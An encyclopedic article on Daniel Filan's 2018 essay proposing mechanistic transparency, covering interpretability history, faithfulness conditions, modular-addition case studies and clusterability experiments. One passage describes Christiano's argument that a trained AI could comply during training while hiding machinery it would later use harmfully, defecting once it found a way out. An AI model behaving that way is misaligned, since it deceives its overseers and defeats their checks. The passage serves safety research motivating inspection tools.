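# Daniel Filan's "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning" (2018)

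## The post and its place in early interpretability research

"Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning" is a short essay on AI safety that Daniel Filan posted to the AI Alignment Forum in July 2018, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Filan proposed building tools that take a trained neural network and produce something like pseudocode, a human-readable description of the algorithm the network carries out. Developers could then read what a system does before running it. He called this mechanistic transparency. It is close to the goal of mechanistic interpretability, now a sizeable research field, which aims to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks.

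Filan wanted a line of research in AI alignment, the effort to build systems that reliably do what their users want even once the systems are far more capable than the users. He required that he could see concretely how the work would help anyone build aligned AI, and that he could make progress on it himself. On the first requirement, he argued that readable networks would be useful in most scenarios for how aligned AI comes about. The exception was a future in which advanced AI looks nothing like modern machine learning, which he thought unlikely. That guess has held up, since the strongest systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks. Because of the second requirement, he turned to existing networks and the methods other researchers had developed for compressing and visualising them.

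### What there is to read in a trained network

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. In the most common design, each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. In symbols, a neuron's output is max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b), where the a's are the previous layer's outputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant.

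Programmers choose the number of layers in a network and the connections between them, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. According to *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a modern network has millions or even billions of these learned values.

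The developers can look at any number in the network, but the numbers have no labels. Chris Olah, a researcher who worked at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. As he describes in his 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, someone reverse engineering such a program doesn't have the variable names, and has to work out which stretches of memory hold a single thing before asking what that thing is. A network is arguably harder to reverse engineer, since it never had human-readable source code.

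Engineers had long complained about this. Luke Muehlhauser gathered some of their complaints in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser ran MIRI at the time. One of the complaints, from 2005, describes a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer".

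### What researchers were asking in 2018

In 2018, "machine learning" mostly meant image classification and "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary. Most people who studied image-recognition networks were not trying to recover an algorithm. A saliency map is a heat map over one input picture that marks the pixels that mattered most to one answer. Researchers usually compute it with derivatives. If s(x) is the network's score for "labrador" on picture x, the map shows, for each pixel i, the size of ∂s/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Such a map can help reveal, for instance, that a classifier relies on the grass behind the dog.

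But a derivative describes a function only near the point where it is taken. Each new image therefore needs its own saliency map, and even many maps together do not give the rule that produced them. Olah describes this as the basic difference between saliency maps and reverse engineering, which tries to understand the whole function.

There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels in which each pixel is either black or white, too many to check a network's behaviour on each one. Yet a modest network for sorting such pictures into ten classes, with one middle layer of 100 neurons, has only 79,400 weights. Those weights are a finite description of what the network does on every possible picture, just as a page of code covers inputs its author never thought of. Olah says he was once invested in the idea of considering only realistic pictures, which are far fewer, but gave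 it up because they still vary in too many ways (any object could be entering the frame from any side). A person may still be unable to make sense of 79,400 numbers, and a modern system has vastly more.

The work that Filan drew on most fell somewhere between these two questions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which Olah and several co-authors published that March in the online journal Distill, criticised saliency maps because single pixels are far removed from concepts like "dog" and because the maps usually cover only one possible answer at a time. Its alternative relied heavily on feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly, and a person looks at the result to guess what the neuron detects. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, many of these images resembled recognisable things such as fur, dog snouts and floppy ears.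 A user could then ask whether the floppy-ear detector had contributed to the answer "labrador retriever", instead of asking about the colour of a pixel.

GoogLeNet produces tens of thousands of neuron activations for a single picture, too many for anyone to go through, so the article also sorted neurons into a few groups. It did this with matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers using a few recurring patterns. Filan singled out both the grouping and the visualisation. He thought the grouping looked like a first step towards the named steps of his pseudocode, and that visualisation would help people understand what each step did. His own example of a good description of an image classifier also mentions floppy ears.

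Filan did not discuss one limitation of these groups. As *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes clear, they explain the network's behaviour on a single image, and each further image requires a new set. The article supplied useful parts, but pseudocode for the whole network needs steps that stay the same from one input to the next.

The description of the field as fixated on saliency maps also fits vision research better than language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers on language models had been examining internal components since about 2016. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal activations to find out what grammatical information the activations contained, and they looked for individual neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. They held their own first workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Filan's post draws on none of this work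 and differs from it mainly in ambition. He wanted an account of the entire computation, whereas a probe shows that some information is present but may not show what the network does with it.

### Safety arguments before the post

The idea that AI programs should be understandable for safety is much older than deep learning. Muehlhauser found that the philosopher Margaret Boden had asked in 1977 for programs that are "intelligible and explicit", so that humans would stay in control.

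Muehlhauser's own argument in the MIRI essay is roughly that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave, but if people can also inspect how it works, they have more ways to check it, including, in the best case, a formal proof that it meets a specification. Unfortunately, the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. Logic-based systems are comparatively easy to check because engineers write down their knowledge as explicit statements, while neural networks are close to the other extreme. Muehlhauser therefore recommended putting extra money into transparent methods and into making opaque methods more transparent.

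Filan's proposal falls under the second recommendation, where it had a precedent. Muehlhauser mentions work from 2005 on extracting human-readable rules from neural networks so that engineers could run safety analyses on the rules. He judged those methods primitive and not yet widely applicable. He also questioned whether people could follow a system of 100,000 logical rules, even if 200 were easy to follow. The same doubt applies to pseudocode, which may be too long to understand even when it's written in a readable language.

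Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a newer argument in February 2018, five months before Filan's post. Christiano worried that a powerful system might do well on average during training and still do something catastrophic in a situation that training never covered. The obvious remedy is to search hard for inputs that cause disasters. Christiano gave the hypothetical example of a search in which finding the Nth way of failing takes 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth would take about 17 minutes and the thirtieth 34 years, while the world outside the laboratory would produce new situations much faster. A second remedy is to prove that no bad input exists, but this requires a precise definition of "bad", which nobody has.

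The remaining option was to look inside the system. Christiano described a thought experiment in which aliens raise humans to solve mathematical problems and test them only by their answers. After a few generations of selection, the humans always comply, and the aliens conclude that they are reliable. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might discover that the humans comply only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way out.

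In the argument behind the story, Christiano was thinking of failures in which a system uses its intelligence for a harmful end, rather than merely blundering. Such a failure needs competent machinery, and training makes machinery competent only if it does something on the training examples. The machinery that would later drive the harmful behaviour should therefore already be active during training, under conditions where it happens to be harmless, and someone with good enough tools could find it there. Christiano called the discussion extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. He also warned that developers who repeatedly find failures this way and train them out may end up removing only the failures they can understand.

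The argument gives a good reason to want transparency but includes almost no detail about the tools needed to achieve it. Christiano's examples of relevant research were work on feature visualisation and a well-known 2014 paper on saliency maps. The aliens could not have learned from a saliency map why the humans were doing the sums. Christiano had also written about "informed oversight", the problem of giving an overseer enough knowledge of how an AI arrived at an output to judge it properly. That work has the same lack of detail about tools. Filan's pseudocode can be read as one proposal for what an adequate tool would have to produce.

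### One day in July

Filan wrote the post in one day during a free course on AI alignment. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality ran the course in the San Francisco Bay Area from 27 June to 14 July 2018, and advertised it in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. CHAI (2018) later reported that Filan attended, in a notice on his work with early-career researchers. According to Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, the organisers gave everyone there the whole of 10 July to write up ideas for the Alignment Forum, which led to 28 posts, including Filan's.

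CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) is dated 10 June, before the course had started. This is almost certainly a mistake for 10 July, because the forum's timestamp is 00:34 on 11 July in Universal Time, which was 5:34 p.m. on 10 July in California.

It also explains why the post takes only about four minutes to read and has no experiments or worked example. The post was somewhat unusual among those Pace lists, since most of the other titles concern probability, counterfactuals, decision theory or utility functions, and very few concern trained networks. Readers seem to have liked it well enough. About seven years later, its score from readers' votes was tied for third among the 28.

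Rohin Shah gave the post its first notice within days, in his weekly digest, the Alignment Newsletter. He put most of the writing day's posts in a catch-all group at the end but listed Filan's separately. He wrote that he would be "really excited to see good work on this agenda", and that such work would be a big step forward for how people design neural networks. Shah, a doctoral student at CHAI like Filan, welcomed the aim but did not discuss whether it could be achieved. One reader who commented on the post had strong doubts that it could.

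### The word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability". They place its first public use in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and others at OpenAI published in Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Filan used "mechanistic transparency" in a title about twenty months before the first of those articles. Going by the dates alone, he might seem to have had the idea first, with the better-known group following him.

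In January 2023, Filan added a note to the top of the post. It had come to his attention, he wrote, that conversations with Olah had likely influenced it, particularly those about the difference between standard and "mechanistic" interpretability. He also mentioned Olah's early experiments, which later grew into the Circuits articles, and apologised for not having made this clear before.

Other evidence is consistent with the note. The thread's opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), ends with a statement of author contributions that dates Olah's attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018. The article also thanks Filan, among others, for comments. Olah had presented its ideas in a conference keynote in 2019, so they were public before the thread began. The comparison between networks and code goes back further,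 to a 2015 essay by Olah that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite.

Olah recalls, in a statement they also quote, that he introduced the term to distinguish his work on circuits from other research "circa 2018, notably saliency maps". Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps, which had led one senior colleague to dismiss all interpretability research. Olah wanted a term that would get such sceptics to take a second look. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worked at the same three companies as Olah, describes him as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding how networks work internally, though a colleague's testimony is weak evidence by itself.

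It is reasonable to conclude that the post is an early public record of an idea already circulating around Olah, not an independent invention. The evidence doesn't establish who said what to whom, since Filan wrote "likely" and the recollections come years after the event. It is also unclear from the note how much of the rest of the post, namely the pseudocode and the conditions he placed on it, came out of those conversations.

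The Circuits researchers later did by hand a little of what Filan had hoped tools would do. In InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars and traced its inputs to the previous layer. Window detectors increase its activation near the top of its field of view, and wheel detectors do so near the bottom. This is much like the description Filan had asked for, in which simple detectors combine into judgements about what a picture shows. The study also found a serious obstacle. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, so interpreting the network one neuron at a time soon becomes confusing. The team also said that it had only begun to explore a single vision model.

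When several of these researchers moved to Anthropic, they took the term with them and applied it to language models. In 2021 they gave it its first explicit definition, by analogy with a programmer who turns a compiled program back into readable source code. The term is now used much more loosely, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current senses, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research on AI. Filan's sense is nearest to the strictest, which requires a complete causal path from a network's inputs to its outputs and would exclude most of the early work published under the name. In a later post, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, he still called the kind of transparency he most wanted "mechanistic" and referred readers to his earlier description. The reference to pseudocode also survives in Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability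 for AI Safety*, which describes the field's aim as specifying a network's computation completely, "potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode".

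## What the readable description must contain and how to check it

Filan's pseudocode may use high-level primitives, which are named steps such as "sort", "argmax" (pick the option with the highest score) or "detect cats". A name like "detect cats" explains little by itself, so each primitive must be explained by its own pseudocode, and so must the steps in that pseudocode. Ideally, this continues down to pieces of network so small that a person could work out their behaviour with pen and paper within an hour.

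The tool that writes the pseudocode may alter the network slightly to make it easier to describe, as long as the network still performs about as well. Filan added that developers should then presumably deploy the altered network, since the pseudocode explains that version exactly.

### The conditions

Filan's first condition is that the pseudocode be faithful to the network. Repeatedly replacing each primitive with its contents until none remain should produce the original network, or one so close that the differences are irrelevant. The pseudocode must therefore match the steps of the network's computation as well as its answers.

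A faithful description also needs primitives that people can understand, because even a printout of the weights is perfectly faithful. Filan's example of bad pseudocode is a 256-layer image classifier written as output = f2(f1(input)), where f1 is the first 128 layers and f2 is the other 128. Substituting the layers for f1 and f2 gives back the network exactly, but the reader learns nothing because each half is still unexplained. Filan wanted primitives such as edge detectors that feed into detectors for floppy ears, spheres and textures, which then combine into a judgement about the picture.

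The divisions should also follow the network's real structure. Filan's test case was convolution, in which a network applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. A detector of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a picture of 28 by 28 pixels in 676 positions. The same layer presented as fully connected, with a weight from every pixel to every output, has 529,984 weights, nearly all zero. A good tool would find that the same nine weights recur and report one detector applied 676 times.

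Finally, a primitive should ideally be understandable enough that people can use it elsewhere for the same function. Filan gave no numerical thresholds for "close enough" or "understandable", so anyone testing a description has to choose them.

### A network with two inputs

A description of a network can pass a test and still be wrong, as a very small example shows. The example network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two neurons. Here relu(z) means max(0, z).

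```
h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
h2 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

If both inputs are always 0 or 1, there are four cases to try, and the description "return 1 if the inputs differ, else 0" is right in all of them. This description is short and easy to understand, but it fails on other inputs. The last column of the table is for a different network, relu(x1 - x2) + relu(x2 - x1), which computes the distance between the inputs.

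| x1, x2 | Network | "1 if the inputs differ" | Distance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |

The original network never compares its inputs. It adds them and applies a function shaped like a tent to the sum:

```
s = x1 + x2
return tent(s)

tent(s):  0      if s is below 0
          s      if s is from 0 to 1
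          2 - s  if s is above 1
```

This version is faithful because expanding the primitive "tent" into relu(s) - 2*relu(s - 1) in the pseudocode gives the original network. The short description would do no harm if the inputs were always 0 or 1, but its accuracy would depend on that assumption. Matching the network on test inputs therefore doesn't make a description faithful. Two networks can give the same output on every test for entirely different reasons, and their outputs may differ on other inputs.

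The same problem arises with trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logic functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several explanations always passed the field's usual tests. For instance, different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms could match its internal states. Filan's substitution test is stricter than comparing answers, but more than one explanation may still pass it, since a network can sometimes be divided in several ways that all expand to the same weights. The choice between them then depends on the condition about real structure.

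### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out by hand how a trained network does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The fixed number was 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. In pseudocode, the algorithm they found is roughly this:

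```
add_mod_113(a, b):
    for each k in 14, 35, 41, 42, 52:
        w = 2πk / 113
        place a on a circle at angle w*a, and b at angle w*b
        combine them into the point at angle w*(a + b)
    for each possible answer c:
        score(c) = weighted sum over k of cos(w*(a + b - c))
    return argmax(score)
```

The "combine" step uses the school trigonometry formula cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a matching one for the sine. Adding 113 to a number brings its point back to the same place on the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. At the correct c every cosine equals 1. With a single k, the best wrong answer would still score about 0.998, so the network adds up five waves to widen the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

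Nanda and colleagues found these few frequencies throughout the network's weights and activations, then tested the algorithm by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 each closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly harmed performance. The loss fell by 70% when they kept those five and deleted the rest.

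These interventions give much better evidence than matching answers, because they act on the steps the explanation proposes. The evidence still doesn't meet Filan's condition. The formulas leave out 79 neurons, and if the network improves when researchers delete everything the algorithm doesn't mention, the original network was also doing something else. One solution, based on Filan's rule about deployment, is to use the cleaned-up network instead.

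One primitive also remained closed. According to Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the 2023 study described what enters and leaves the middle layer but not how the layer turns one into the other. They opened that layer in a related kind of network, which averages the two points on the circle. The average lies at the halfway angle, w(a+b)/2, so the neurons have to double the angle. Yip and colleagues showed that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral over an angle φ:

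∫ relu[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. When they tried every input, the network's sum differed from the ideal integral by 3 to 5%. From the explanation alone, without trying the inputs, they could guarantee only an upper bound on the error of 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel out. Such a guarantee is a demanding test of an explanation, and the bound is loose even for this tiny network.

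Researchers named the averaging method "pizza" and the original one "clock", and both can occur in the same network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers and the output combines their evidence. Filan's format can accommodate both views, since one primitive near the top may expand into different pseudocode in different networks. McCracken and colleagues also recount that an earlier group proposed a general explanation covering both modular addition and the combining of permutations, but others found a different mechanism when they examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions.

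A description can perform the task far better than the network it describes. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained simpler networks to add modulo 97 and deliberately corrupted some of the training answers. With 30% corrupted, the networks got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then extracted the main wave from each neuron's weights, replaced the weights with ideal waves, and got 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that most of the correct algorithm was already present in the weights. That may well be true, but a developer who read the idealized version as a description of the original network would wrongly believe that the original could add.

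*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence on reuse. It reports the same trigonometric addition in a diffusion model (a kind of network that generates images) trained to do the sums with pictures. A primitive that recurs in such a different network is probably not just an artefact of one training run, but its recurrence is weaker evidence of reuse than moving a working part from one network to another would be.

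### Programs extracted automatically

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, whereas Filan had asked for tools. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a tool that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and updates a set of numbers, called its hidden state, after each item. The idea of describing such a network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states dates to at least 1992, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

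The tool first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then looks for clusters among the network's hidden states. In the network for adding binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. The tool labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, tabulates which state follows which, and searches for simple formulas that reproduce the table. Finally, it writes the formulas as a program.

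This worked on 32 of 62 tasks. In some failures, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted. In others, the network didn't use separate states. For example, the networks kept track of a continuous quantity to find the most frequent number in a list.

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program got every answer right. This tests the program against the task, but faithfulness requires comparing the program with the network. The network only had to pass a batch of 65,536 examples, and there are 1,048,576 possible pairs of ten-bit numbers. Michaud and colleagues also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the addition program is correct for every such pair. The proof applies to the program, so developers would benefit from it by deploying the program in place of the network.

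Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, came closer to Filan's specification by starting from a faithful description. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Their method translates the whole network into a RASP program, and the translation is exact if one of the network's operations can be replaced by a simpler one. The method then removes and simplifies lines while checking the program's outputs against the network's. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which in effect count the characters and pick the most common.

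Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. That is a loose standard for safety, where the behaviour that matters may be rare. Their method succeeded on 9 of 14 simple artificial languages and on all eight algorithmic tasks where they had a network that could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. It failed on the networks that couldn't handle longer inputs. They attribute these failures to the networks, which probably contain no short program to extract. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

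### Who decides what a primitive means

Michaud's addition program names its variables a, b, c and d. The researchers recognised b as the carry bit, the 1 carried to the next column in addition. The program is readable largely because people already knew how carrying works.

Max Kanwal raised this problem in a comment under Filan's post. He could imagine a mathematical theory for dividing a network into parts, but thought that connecting those parts to "semantic interpretability", meaning concepts that make sense to people, would be at least as hard. He suggested that a person might guide the tool and label each step as it went.

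Filan suggested in reply that primitives should become easier to understand as a reader breaks them down into smaller functions, because smaller functions do less. There might also be a mathematical theory of what people find interpretable enough. Failing that, researchers could try many methods, keep one that seems to work, and study the properties of its output. Visualisation could give a sense of what a primitive responds to even if its workings remain obscure. He hoped that sensibly built primitives would be easier to visualise in a well-trained network, as already seemed true of neurons.

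Later work gives mixed support to the point about size. Michaud and colleagues print two programs that add up the last five numbers in a list. One stores the five numbers and adds them. The other is also correct and about as short, but it contains lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480", and few readers would guess what it does. The difference comes from the tool's weight-simplifying step.

Trying many methods has worked better. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed much harder to read than those that add, because the usual analysis found a jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had lacked the right concept for analyzing them. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the analysis lists the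 numbers by exponent, the jumble becomes a few clean frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by applying the addition algorithm to the exponents.

A later forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, offers a test of whether someone has understood a description. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, then has to carry it out with a pen and blank paper, without further access to it. Someone could do this, however slowly, with a game-playing search procedure, but nobody could memorise the weights of a large network. The post presents Filan's proposal as a way of extracting algorithms that pass, and Filan replied that this was how he currently thought about mechanistic transparency. Another reader objected that a large decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, would also fail because nobody could remember all the questions, even though each one is clear.

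## How to make a network easier to take apart

Wei Dai, the programmer who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, doubted that Filan's plan could work. He argued from experience that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's, especially if the other person wasn't aiming for clarity. He had once rewritten an entire data-compression routine because he couldn't find the cause of a bug in it. His version was easier to follow but ran significantly slower.

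Dai expected neural networks to be much worse. He guessed that a human-level system trained only for capability would decompile into so many modules, with so many interactions, that no team could understand it. He called this "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". He thought training for understandability as well might be far harder, perhaps impossible. People would have to judge whether each version was understandable, which is expensive, and the resulting system would probably perform worse. Dai saw more hope for an AI built from separately trained modules, since developers could decompile just the small ones that mattered most for safety.

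Filan's answer was that human judgements might not be necessary. Some fairly simple quantity, which a computer can measure, might bring understandability with it. Developers could then use regularisation, which means adding a penalty during training so that the network comes to have a wanted property. Training would minimise

error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Filan doubted that separate modules would be enough. If the modules were small, nobody would quite know how to combine them into a general AI, or a huge number of them might pass errors along to one another. If they were large, each would be hard to read in its own right. He still hoped that somebody would try the small ones.

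### Compression as a route to understanding

The post had already given some reasons to think a suitable quantity exists, most of them from research on compressing networks. Compressing something well requires finding its regularities, which is a large part of understanding it. Filan cited several theories that connect compression and understanding, including Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For example, a million digits of π look random, but a few lines of code can generate them. The connection is loose, however, since a zip file is shorter than the text inside it but much harder to read.

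Filan's more practical reasons came from two ways of shrinking a trained network. Pruning removes the network's weakest connections, which leaves fewer interactions to describe and, Filan thought, probably makes the network more modular. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example as 0.73 instead of 0.7312846, and networks often work nearly as well afterwards. Filan inferred from this that the steps of the pseudocode don't depend on one another through tiny details of the weights. That rules out one kind of dependence between steps, but a network with coarse weights can still have an enormous number of interactions. He looked to matrix factorisation to find the steps themselves.

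### Measuring how well a network divides

Filan and several co-authors then tried to measure modularity, the degree to which parts of a network work independently enough for people to understand them one at a time. As a stand-in, they used clusterability, a measure of how well the neurons divide into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Clusterability depends only on the weights, so measuring it doesn't require running the network or interpreting any neuron.

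They treated the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if there is a weight between them. The strength of the line is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. The score for a division into k groups is the n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of lines leaving group i) / (total strength of lines attached to neurons in group i)

The denominator counts each line inside the group twice, once for each end. Suppose a network has two groups whose internal lines have total strengths of 8 and 3, and the lines between the groups have a total strength of 4. The first group contributes 4/(16 + 4) = 0.2 and the second 4/(6 + 4) = 0.4, so the n-cut is 0.6, where a lower value means a cleaner division.

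Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, also explain the score as a probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick a line end attached to that group, favoring stronger lines, the chance that the line leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. In the example, that chance is 0.3. Most of their experiments used 12 groups, and in those an n-cut of 6 means a line picked this way leaves its group half the time.

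Finding the best division is intractable for large graphs, so they used an approximate method, spectral clustering. It computes k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which give each neuron a position in k-dimensional space. Neurons with strong connections to each other tend to be close together in this space. A standard algorithm then sorts the neurons into k groups based on their positions.

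A network can also have a low n-cut simply because most of its weights are zero and a few are large, since almost any arrangement of such weights will divide fairly well. To test for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights within each layer many times and scored every shuffled copy. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, its score depends on where its weights are, and not just on their sizes.

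They reported their first results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), using four groups and 320 shuffles. The networks had four middle layers of 256 neurons, and pruning removed 90% of their weights. Of ten networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven were more clusterable than all their shuffles. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, were too. Only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

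Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the counts to ten, ten and nine. This was a surprise because dropout should make each neuron rely on many others. But the differences in score were small. On MNIST without dropout, the average n-cut was 2.000 for the trained networks and 2.042 for the shuffles, or 50% and 51% as probabilities. Dropout lowered the figure for the trained networks to 46%. Filan and his co-authors described the networks as "still rather monolithic", which seems right when about half the connection strength crosses between groups.

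They also trained networks on random images with random labels. When the networks failed to learn the labels, they were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the networks memorised 3,000 labels, all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled versions, and they scored about the same as networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, not merely from the training procedure. But memorising random labels presumably involves no meaningful subtasks, so a good score doesn't imply that the clusters correspond to anything a person would recognise.

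### A penalty for tangled connections

The 2021 work tested Filan's reply to Dai by using clusterability as the simple quantity. The n-cut is hard to use in training because it depends on a division that can change abruptly. Filan and colleagues instead penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering. Mathematicians have proved that when the kth smallest eigenvalue is low, the graph can be divided into k groups with only weak connections between them. The eigenvalues also change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training can push them down.

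Computing eigenvalues was slow, partly because of a coding mistake that the team noticed only when the paper was ready. So they tested the penalty on small networks, with three middle layers of 64 neurons, and shrank the MNIST digits to 7 by 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks of each kind.

| Penalty | Pruning | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
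| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 0.957 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 0.934 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 0.959 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 0.896 |

In pruned networks, the penalty reduced the chance of leaving a group from 59% to 46%. The error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half on a very easy task, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as small. Dai had predicted a loss of this kind.

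Without pruning, the penalty still lowered the n-cut and did not affect accuracy, but the trained networks had higher n-cuts than copies of themselves with the weights randomly shuffled. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that makes almost any arrangement of them easier to divide. A simple measure can therefore improve without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure.

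A method that needed less computation worked better. Before training, the researchers put each neuron into one of ten groups at random, weakened the connections between groups and strengthened those within them. They then trained the networks as usual. The resulting networks were more clusterable and no less accurate. But neither method made convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, more clusterable. Large convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles, even though they had been given no special treatment.

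### Whether the clusters did anything

To be described in pseudocode, a group of neurons has to do a recognisable job. Filan reports two tests of this in his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024). A group is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond consistently to similar features of the input. The researchers compared each group with random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

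Removing the clusters did more damage than removing random sets of neurons, and it was easier to construct an image that activated all of a cluster's neurons at once. However, the clusters didn't seem to specialise in particular classes, such as dogs or trucks, and some were neither important nor coherent. This is some progress, but the clusters are still far from being steps that someone could label "detect cats".

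The dissertation also describes networks trained to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which the player receives 10 for reaching a coin and zero before that. Filan trained probes on the networks' internal activations and couldn't accurately recover the distance to the coin, even though the networks predicted the reward accurately on ordinary test data. Edited pictures in which the player jumped up to the coin, instead of dropping onto it, made the networks predict the wrong reward. A computer-generated image of coloured shapes received a predicted reward of 724. The standard tools were good at showing what the networks failed to represent, but they didn't clearly show what the networks computed instead.

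By then Filan's aim had changed little, but he was more guarded about how to reach it. He contrasted two ways of thinking about a network, as a collection of features that people can recognise or as a computer program with many steps, and mostly took the second. He wrote that understanding the program would require an automatic way to find structure larger than single neurons, because modern networks have up to trillions of weights. No widely accepted method could do this without first choosing a particular input or already having an interpretation.

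### Training with almost no connections

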